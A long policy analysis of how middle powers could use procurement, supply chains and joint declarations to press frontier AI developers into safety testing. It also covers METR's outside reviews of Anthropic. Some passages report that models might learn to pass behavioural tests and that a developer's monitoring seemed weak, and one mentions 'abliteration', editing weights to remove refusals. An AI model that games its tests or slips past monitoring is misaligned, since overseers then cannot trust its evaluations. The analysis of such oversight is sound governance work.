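Even where a separate version is possible, a developer may not want one. Suppose a developer retrains a model to fix a fault, and keeping the old version for other countries would mean testing every update twice, at a cost of $30 million a year. If customers elsewhere do not mind the fix, the developer saves money by giving it to all of them. But if the new version refuses so many legitimate chemistry questions that the developer would lose $100 million in sales elsewhere, it will keep both versions. Safety measures that customers hardly notice are therefore the most likely to spread.

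Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, lists indivisibility as only one of its five conditions. The others are a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, and a target that cannot move away, such as consumers. An alliance that included the EU would have the market and the consumers. A voluntary standard is not strict enough unless members make compliance a condition of purchase.

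### Government contracts

Public procurement is the easiest form of leverage to use, because a government needs no new treaty to decide what it buys. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that governments could already demand auditability and human oversight in their AI contracts. Brookings suggests that middle powers make their procurement commitments binding and reciprocal, although the aim of that proposal is to give their own AI companies large, reliable customers.

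Governments are a small part of the market, but a developer has good reason to believe their threats to buy elsewhere. Suppose they account for an eighth of AI sales in each country, close to the share of national output that rich-country governments spend on purchases. Each of the twelve governments then controls 0.25% of the developer's profit, compared with 2% for its country's whole market. If there is a 90% chance they carry out the threat, the developer's expected loss is $22.5 million per country and $270 million for the group. That is more than a third of the expected loss when the twelve threaten to withhold their whole markets, and nearly as much as the cost of compliance. Adding banks and hospitals that a regulator can instruct would probably make up the difference.

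Trade law limits how governments can use this power. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement covers the United States and most of the richer countries in the group. It bars members from favouring domestic suppliers in the contracts it covers, but it allows technical requirements that apply to everyone equally. A testing requirement that Canadian and Californian companies must both meet is much safer legally than one written to exclude Californian companies. Officials would also have to check which models are in the products they buy, because a ministry often gets a frontier model as part of an office software package from a supplier other than the model's developer.

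Consistency is the harder limit. If a defence ministry gets an exemption because it urgently needs the best model, other ministries will ask for one, and the 90% in the example will fall.

### Chips, data centres and staff

Several middle powers supply things that developers cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and Japan is a major supplier of materials and production equipment. In theory, this gives these countries far more leverage than making up 2% of a developer's sales would.

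This leverage is hard to direct at particular developers, however. ASML sells machines to chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC. They make processors for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies that rent them to developers. If the Netherlands withheld the machines, the embargo would hurt every developer, including those that met the standard, and it would hurt Taiwan and ASML first. It would also take effect slowly, since chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. Withholding memory would work faster because each new processor needs more of it. But under a South Korean embargo, two of the country's biggest companies would lose their best customers.

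The United States can also interfere with such a plan. Its export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings points out, so the Dutch government does not fully control what ASML sells. The United States and the middle powers also depend on each other. Noetra, Japan's main industrial AI project, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and an American licence condition could delay them.

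For these reasons Brookings advises middle powers not to use their position in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. That seems right for a safety standard. Cutting off memory chips because a developer refused an outside test would be disproportionate, and the developer would know it, so q would be close to zero. The supply chain is more useful as a deterrent, because it makes Washington more hesitant to punish the countries that joined.

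Data-centre sites offer more moderate leverage. Developers are short of computing and need land, electricity and permits, so a country with spare electricity could approve a site only if the developer agreed to the standard. But a developer that dislikes Canada's terms can ask Norway or the United Arab Emirates. The alliance would help by getting its members to ask for the same terms, much as Mark Carney proposed at Davos, though countries outside it could still offer easier ones.

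A host government's bargaining position improves after construction, because the company has spent billions on a building it cannot move and the government can still change taxes and permits. Political economists call this an obsolescing bargain. Companies protect themselves with long contracts and investment treaties, and a cautious developer could keep its newest models' weights in the United States. A government that changed the terms once would also find it harder to attract the next project.

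Research talent gives governments the least control. Many leading researchers come from middle powers, but governments cannot order them home, and their return would not make a Californian company run more tests. Governments can offer visas, computing and interesting work, and American immigration policy might help them recruit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed immigration limits among the possible constraints on its technical hiring. The most practical use of returning researchers would be to staff the bodies that test models, because a government without expertise cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one.

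### The sceptics' case

Anton Leicht doubts that any of this will influence frontier development. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, technology rules once spread abroad because few people in politics paid them much attention, but that period is over. The US government now treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity, and no international agreement will bind it. The EU's AI Act, the leading attempt at such rules, has faced repeated delays, and Leicht thinks enforcing it against frontier developers would be politically fragile. Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption and get few of its gains, so their bargaining position is getting worse. Leicht concludes that trying to constrain developers from outside has become counterproductive, and that these governments should concentrate on how AI is deployed.

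Most of this diagnosis is hard to dispute, but the advice is closer to the alliance's plan than it first appears. A condition in a hospital's purchasing contract is a rule about deployment. It needs no authority over Californian companies, and it attracts less attention in Washington than a law with worldwide fines. Whether such conditions change how a company trains and tests its models is still in dispute. They can if they require something that a developer cannot easily confine to one country, but only if enough buyers insist on it.

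Leicht's point about timing is harder to answer. If an alliance takes three years to agree on a text, its members may by then depend even more on American models and be less willing to refuse one. This is a reason to start with a short procurement standard and add to it later.

Another objection is that governments no longer have the most influence. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies already have the influence that middle powers hope for, and notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual output and above Japan's. The comparison is misleading, because market value is a price for all of a company's future profits, while output is what a country produces in one year. Newman also notes that the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two clashed over military use. This partly counts against the objection,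 because it suggests that a state can still seriously harm a leading developer. But that state was the United States, so the case doesn't show that middle powers could do the same.

#### Money and dependence

The scale of American investment makes the imbalance worse. Private investors put almost $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Brookings. That is more than 23 times the reported figure for China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Spending on this scale is a strong argument against trying to outspend American companies, but a weaker one against an alliance of customers, because companies that have borrowed and built so much need buyers everywhere and would lose more if shut out of a foreign market. The same investment also makes slow safety tests more expensive for developers, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives observes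 that investors who have committed so much capital push companies to deploy quickly.

Dependence on American models is the most serious weakness. The order of June 2026, an export-control directive, covered two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls usually stop goods at a border, but this one applied to people, including foreign nationals already working in the United States. The countries that lost access had done nothing wrong. A member government now has to consider that Washington could withdraw a model its hospitals and banks rely on, whatever the developer wants. Because of that reliance, the government's threat to give up the model voluntarily will sound less convincing.

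But dependence is partly a choice. Brookings recommends spreading purchases across suppliers and making software portable, so that users can switch models without rebuilding everything. The cost of portability is modest, and a ministry that can change suppliers in a week can credibly threaten to do so and is better protected against the next American order.

Many of the best substitutes, though, are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Once an alliance member had the hardware, it could run one on its own servers, and neither superpower's export rules could stop it. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no safety framework. An alliance that excluded an American developer for refusing a test and then switched to an untested Chinese model would defeat its own purpose. It would also have little leverage over the Chinese developer, because blocking sales would do little harm to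 a company that gives its model away.

#### Retaliation

American trade pressure has already worked against a single country. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Many other countries could face similar pressure. The 260 complaints that technology lobby groups filed with US trade negotiators concern rules in more than 40 countries, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, with Canada, the EU and Brazil among the main targets. Most of the complaints are about older disputes, especially limits on moving data across borders, and safety testing is not among the largest categories, so a modest testing standard might escape attention for a while.

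If it did not, Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use its security relationships to discourage members. It could also use Section 232, a trade provision that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. Japan and South Korea, which would hold out longest against a tariff, rely on American troops for their defence and might leave first if Washington threatened to withdraw that protection.

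A group can resist better than Canada could alone if its members treat pressure on one as pressure on all. Since 2023, an EU law has let the bloc respond jointly when a foreign government uses trade to coerce a member state. An alliance could promise something smaller, such as sharing stocks of chips with a member that loses its licences. Without such an arrangement, the United States can deal with the members one at a time, starting with the most exposed.

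The US government can also put pressure on developers. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation, and EconoTimes adds that the company sees a risk of visa measures against its staff. A developer that signed a foreign standard against the US government's wishes would have to add this risk to the cost of complying. Suppose, in the earlier example, that signing raises the chance of losing $10 billion in American business by two percentage points. That adds an expected $200 million to the $300 million compliance cost, so the alliance would need nine members at 2% each instead of six, and at 1.2% each even all twelve would fall short.

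## What have middle powers agreed and enacted so far?

By early December 2026, middle powers had agreed on two non-binding joint declarations about frontier AI. Most also have their own rules or guidance, but these differ widely and rarely oblige a developer to do anything. Their plans for new shared institutions are still proposals.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as governments gathered for the UN General Assembly. The short text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

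1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
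3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The signatories addressed their request for "mandatory" tests to companies, and none promised to pass a law requiring the tests, though some may well want one. A developer could therefore claim to have met the request by writing a testing rule for itself, as most leading developers already have.

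The request for an international institution is also tentative, since a government can explore an idea for years. It differs from the plan for a small alliance because it would take the question to all UN members. The text includes no capability thresholds, so an institution would have to settle those before it could convene anyone.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. (Stanciuc counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The group includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. It also includes Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This makes it much more varied than the coalition of like-minded democracies Mark Carney described at Davos.

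The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India, South Korea and Brazil did not sign. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that the US government was at the same time rejecting any push to regulate AI.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies and governments signed this declaration, unlike the Call for Control.

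The table sets out the main promises, using the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Who | Promise | Wording that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline, and no named body to write it |
| Everyone | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
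| Everyone | Share information about serious incidents | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Governments | Clarify in law who is responsible for large-scale damage | They "recognize the need" to do so |
| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds" |
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
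| Developers | Support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Developers | Build mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Developers | Set up clear internal governance with independent oversight | They are "committed to working on" it |

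The promise on independent testing has so many qualifications that it probably requires nothing new. Suppose a government institute needs four weeks with each model before launch, and a developer gives it one. The developer can keep to one week because that is consistent with its existing practice. A developer that admits no outside testers at all can argue that testing would not be appropriate. C, the added cost of complying in the earlier inequality, is therefore close to zero.

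The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is firmer. It covers models that a company is still training or using only internally, which many safety rules leave out. However, developers did not agree on when they would have to use the mechanisms. The promise also offers little protection when anyone can download a model's weights, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. Developers acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", in which someone edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they made no specific promise to prevent it.

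In the most demanding sentence of the Paris Call, all signatories promise "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They also say that independent third parties should evaluate compliance. The strength of the Paris Call depends heavily on domestic rules, because there is nothing to comply with where a national authority has no standard for frontier models.

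#### Who signed

The text stayed open for new endorsements, so official lists differ. The latest, which the Dutch government published on 10 November, names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated the evening before, names six of these countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI of Tokyo, and four research and civil society groups.

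The wording also differs slightly. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission is probably left over from an earlier draft, but it means that two official texts are in circulation, and they differ on one of the hardest subjects to agree on.

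*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China and Meta did not sign either, nor did Google, even though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been one of the industry's most prominent supporters of common standards. Germany and the European Commission, which had signed the Call for Control, were also missing from the 10 November list.

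Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call for Control in September and the Paris Call in November. They asked for mandatory testing in the first but accepted testing "as appropriate" in the second, perhaps to get OpenAI and Anthropic to sign. In return, the governments got shutdown mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers, neither of which the Call for Control mentions.

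#### The missing risk limits

Macron presented the meeting as a success, saying that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility. But the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) criticised the declaration for lacking means of enforcement and setting no shared risk limits, Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting.

A shared limit would set what every developer must do when a test gives a particular result. For example, the signatories could agree that nobody may release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus unless specified safeguards are in place. Without one, two companies can get the same result and one can release its model while the other holds back. Developers' own safety frameworks already leave them this freedom, and several developers have used it to loosen their rules.

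CeSIA had a stake in this question before the Paris meeting. It helps lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The declaration fell well short of that goal.

There is a reasonable case for agreeing on methods before limits. If one laboratory tests a model for an hour and another tests it for a month, they may reach different conclusions, so a limit that depended on their results would not be shared in practice. The common evaluation framework in the Paris Call could fix this, but the signatories set no date for finishing it and did not promise to agree on limits afterwards.

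### What the countries have enacted at home

The best evidence on domestic rules comes from Schwab and colleagues, who mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official sources for statutes, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They then sorted the provisions into four areas:

| Area | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
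|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks to a whole sector or society | Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision, but only four have a binding one |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a model or check claims about it | 136 provisions, six of them in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans on a use, capability or outcome, and ways to detect a breach | 127 prohibitions, of which 56% leave out who would notice a breach |
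| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own |

The researchers normally treated each section of a document as one record. They noted its area, its legal force and who had to act. A gap in the data means that they completed a search and found nothing, because they recorded those searches too. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

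Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. This figure doesn't measure how strictly a country governs AI, because a long voluntary guideline can produce twenty records while a powerful article in a statute produces one. The study also excludes defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules.

Most of these provisions do little to make outsiders check a developer's work. Of the 136 on evaluation, 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow or require assessment by an independent third party. Some are counted in both groups because they let organisations choose. The provisions also place duties slightly more often on deployers, the organisations that use a model, than on the companies that provide it. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with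 a named authority, so under most of them an organisation could find and document a serious problem without having to report it to one.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding duty on a model developer to undergo evaluation. But in their more detailed discussion, they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that reaches developers. The law's wording may explain the difference. Under Article 30, a company that offers AI for high-impact uses such as health care must make an effort to have it verified or certified beforehand, so it can comply without completing a test.

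The sample includes six non-EU signatories of the Call for Control: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of them has the mandatory testing that their leaders asked for. South Africa has no provision in any of the four areas, and withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Kenya has a demanding bill, but it has not passed. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect the government to move to general AI regulation.

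These leaders may be asking for international rules because they doubt they could impose national ones. A country with 2% of a developer's market has good reason to wait for others to act. But if every signatory waits, the Paris Call's promise of strict compliance with national standards will continue to have little effect.

Bills in other countries have also stalled. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. Two Chilean experts expected Chile's bill to go no further in its present form, because academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text.

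### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan make a useful comparison because they have equal shares of Claude.ai use but have approached frontier AI very differently.

South Korea passed a general AI law, the Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, it is the only jurisdiction in the sample apart from the EU to have created its own binding duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The Act and its enforcement decree work in three steps:

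1. A developer's model crosses the decree's threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the same figure that California uses.
2. The developer must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system for managing them.
3. If the developer falls short, the government can order it to correct the problem and fine it if it refuses.

The law covers foreign companies, and large ones must appoint a representative in South Korea so that officials have someone to contact. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The law also does not name any catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over a model or help with biological weapons.

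South Korea's rules on incident reporting are weaker still. The Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, with no fixed deadline and no penalty. Those guidelines wouldn't require anyone to report serious harm caused by a model in a hospital. In mid-2026, the government was consulting on a further notice for developers above the compute threshold, which could close part of this gap.

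Japan has provisions in all four areas, but none is in binding law. Its parliament passed an AI law in 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use and has no penalties for developers. The government relies on guidance and its own purchasing instead. Under its 2026 procurement guideline, a supplier of generative AI must complete check sheets covering conformity and testing. The buying ministry verifies the system before using it and again after a major update to the model.

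The second check suits frontier AI unusually well, because developers update their models often and an update can introduce new faults. But it applies only to products the government buys, so a Japanese company can use an untested model from the same developer without breaking the guideline.

Even so, Japan's approach may give developers a stronger financial reason to comply. In the earlier example, losing one government's own contracts would cost a developer $25 million a year in profit, more than a thousand times South Korea's maximum fine. This comparison leaves out other reasons to obey a law, including legal advice, reputation and the risk of tougher legislation. But it suggests that a weak statute can give a government less influence than a purchasing rule that officials enforce.

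Japan and South Korea would also struggle to combine their rules because they decide which models to cover in different ways. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, fifteen, including Japan, only describe it or name what it produces. The EU and South Korea add a measurable threshold, but theirs differ by a factor of ten. Mistral's Large 4, for example, probably falls between the two thresholds. Countries can use the same test without sharing a definition, but they would need a shared definition as well to create a common duty to run it.

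### The Canada–EU summit

Canada and the EU went further than a declaration when their leaders met in Montreal on 29 and 30 October 2026 and launched an "Alliance for the Future" covering trade, defence, energy and technology. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) said they aimed to bring their standards closer through CETA, their existing trade agreement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) describes the alliance as open to a "variable geometry of like-minded nations", the phrase Carney had used at Davos.

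*Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) reports a commitment to work towards mutual recognition of AI safety assessments, the most important outcome for frontier AI. Mutual recognition means that each side accepts the other's tests or certificates as its own. CETA already provides for this with goods such as toys and machinery. An approved Canadian laboratory can test a machine against European rules, and European authorities accept its certificate. The two sides must trust each other's laboratories, but they do not need identical rules.

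A similar arrangement for AI would let an evaluator in Montreal test a model once for both markets, reducing the developer's costs and delays. But Canada does not require an assessment for frontier models, and EU law lets developers carry out the required tests themselves, so neither requires an outside assessment that the other could recognise. They would first have to decide who can assess a model and what the assessment must cover.

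Canada also joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme, which includes 14 machines, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). Canadian researchers can now apply to use JUPITER, a very powerful supercomputer in Germany. This could help scientists study and test AI models, but it gives neither Canada nor Europe any new power over developers.

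The EU and Canada also finished negotiating a digital trade agreement (European Commission, *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement*, 2026), but it was not yet in force in early November. Scott notes that it preserves each side's ability to regulate its digital economy, so it should leave room for safety requirements.

Most of the other technology plans, including mutual recognition of safety assessments, were only proposals. Scott found that just three had moved further: the trade negotiations, a pact between competition authorities and Canada's place in the supercomputing programme.

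### Plans for a board and for the G20

Canada also wants a new international body. In September, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his international counterparts (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December, he told reporters in Ottawa that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

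The proposed name, a technology stability board, recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no legal power over banks and, like the Basel Committee, relies on its members to regulate the banks in their own countries. An AI board made up of middle powers would not include the home regulator of most leading developers. A board based on the G7 would include the United States, which can regulate most of them, but it would then need American agreement.

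The United Kingdom will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

The G20 is an attractive forum because it includes the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil and South Korea, which have signed neither declaration. However, it works by consensus and its statements are not binding. The AI principles it endorsed at Osaka in 2019 were too general to require any particular test. If the US government still opposes regulation in 2027, Britain will probably have to choose between a vague text that everyone accepts and a precise one that only some members support.

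Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help middle powers cooperate. This cooperation and Britain's work through the G20 could support each other if Britain first agreed on a detailed standard with a smaller group and then invited the rest of the G20 to adopt it. The British government might be reluctant to start with a smaller group if it needed American support for its G20 summit.

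### How close is this to an alliance?

To influence developers, an alliance would need a common text, common institutions and common consequences for companies that fall short. Middle powers have made the most progress on the text. Of the twelve countries in the earlier estimate of market size, eight have signed at least one of the two declarations, but only Canada and the Netherlands have signed both.

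Brazil, India, South Korea and Switzerland have signed neither. These four account for between two-fifths and half of the twelve countries' use of Claude.ai, so their absence greatly reduces the group's potential leverage. South Korea's absence is especially surprising because it has done more than most signatories to regulate developers.

The main shared institution is an international network through which government institutes compare their methods for evaluating AI. Paris Call signatories recognised that the network could make evaluation results easier to compare. Some members also have bilateral agreements, such as the AI security partnership described in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). But no joint body can decide whether a developer has kept its promises, and neither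 declaration creates a secretariat to keep its text up to date.

The members of the Paris Call have not agreed on common consequences for developers that break it. No government has promised to stop buying from such a developer, or to support another government that stops. Signing has therefore done little to raise q, the chance that a developer loses a market if it refuses to comply. For now the members have a shared position and some habits of cooperation, but they are well short of an alliance.

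Japan already makes suppliers complete safety checks, and the other eight countries on the November list could adopt the same check sheets for their own purchases without a treaty. By the earlier estimates, all nine countries together supply about 5% or 6% of Anthropic's revenue, and government contracts would be only a fraction of that. That is too little to force an expensive change, but it might be enough to secure something that costs little, such as publishing the safety report on the day a model is released.

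## Who would check that a developer meets the standard?

Government institutes and nonprofits already test frontier models, but usually only because the developer gives them access. An alliance that wanted developers to meet its standard would need checks that a developer could fail and evaluators able to carry them out.

### The five steps of a check

1. **A testable requirement.** The standard is specific enough that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether the developer had met it.
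2. **Access.** The evaluator can use the model and see the internal records that bear on the requirement.
3. **A competent evaluator.** The people doing the work know how to find faults and can keep the developer's secrets.
4. **A published result.** Customers and governments learn what the evaluator found.
5. **A consequence.** Somebody acts on a bad result.

A check fails if any of these steps fails. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the check would work only about a third of the time.

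A developer could meet the requirement that "an independent body must test every frontier model before release" by paying a consultancy to try out the model for an afternoon. A testable version would specify who counts as independent, which dangers to test for, how long the testers get, and that they must have the final version. It would also have to define release. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can be at work inside a company for months before the public hears of it. A rule tied to public launch would miss any harm the model did there during that time.

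Some dangers are hard to write a requirement for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on behavioural tests may only have learned to pass them. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, therefore wants outsiders to produce and publish more evidence before anyone discusses auditing. This suggests that an alliance should first require certain tests and publication of the results, then add pass marks once the tests are good enough.

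In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days through an API, which lets outsiders send a model tasks and read its answers. METR used five tasks to judge how far the model could speed up AI research. Outsiders with this kind of access can find out what a model is able to do, but not much about how the company trained it or how well it guards the weights.

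METR has the expertise for such work, but an evaluator that holds developers' secrets is also a target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. Two months later, others tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, and it treated both incidents as near misses. Setting up separate testing teams in twelve governments would give thieves more targets.

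METR drafted the published summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. According to the summary, METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. A buyer who reads only that "METR tested this model" could easily assume that METR had done both. METR also has no authority to delay a launch, and no customer had promised to wait for its verdict.

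### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the fullest example so far of a developer submitting to outside scrutiny by choice. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access and tokens (credit for running their models), according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The terms differed from one review to the next:

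| Published | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: Opus 5.5 | The model, through an API | Could edit the summary | METR approved the edited text |
| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part | Minor wording changes, no redactions |
| November: speed of research | Internal data, staff interviews and a private risk report | Could redact non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence from the main assessment |

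The October review assessed the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had said in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested.

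This finding is useful, and outsiders could not have reached it from the published report. If the models are safe mostly because of what they cannot yet do, that reassurance will not last as they improve. But the review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own document. They could judge whether its argument was coherent but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed.

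METR had much more access for the November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

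In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

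The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it matters to a reader checking whether a company has reached a threshold. That reader wants to know how close the company is, and only someone with the private version could tell.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that METR could publish its conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

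The evidence that remained is consistent with progress having barely sped up or having nearly tripled its pace. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence that readers cannot see.

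Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable. If the redacted pages explained how to speed up AI research, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was there to measure. But the same reason would also justify redacting a lot of embarrassing material, and the company decides what falls under it. METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. An alliance could go further by having a government institute read the unredacted evidence in confidence, then say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

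#### Access by consent

A company that grants access can also narrow it. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

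Gyges (2026) thinks these weaknesses are fatal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

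Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor and the supervisor can order it to change. The point about independence looks weaker than it did when Gyges made it in mid-September, because METR has since published two unwelcome reviews of Anthropic, one of them just as the company was preparing to list its shares. The reviews show that evaluators with friendly ties to a developer can still criticize it, though it is impossible to tell whether METR would have been harsher without those ties.

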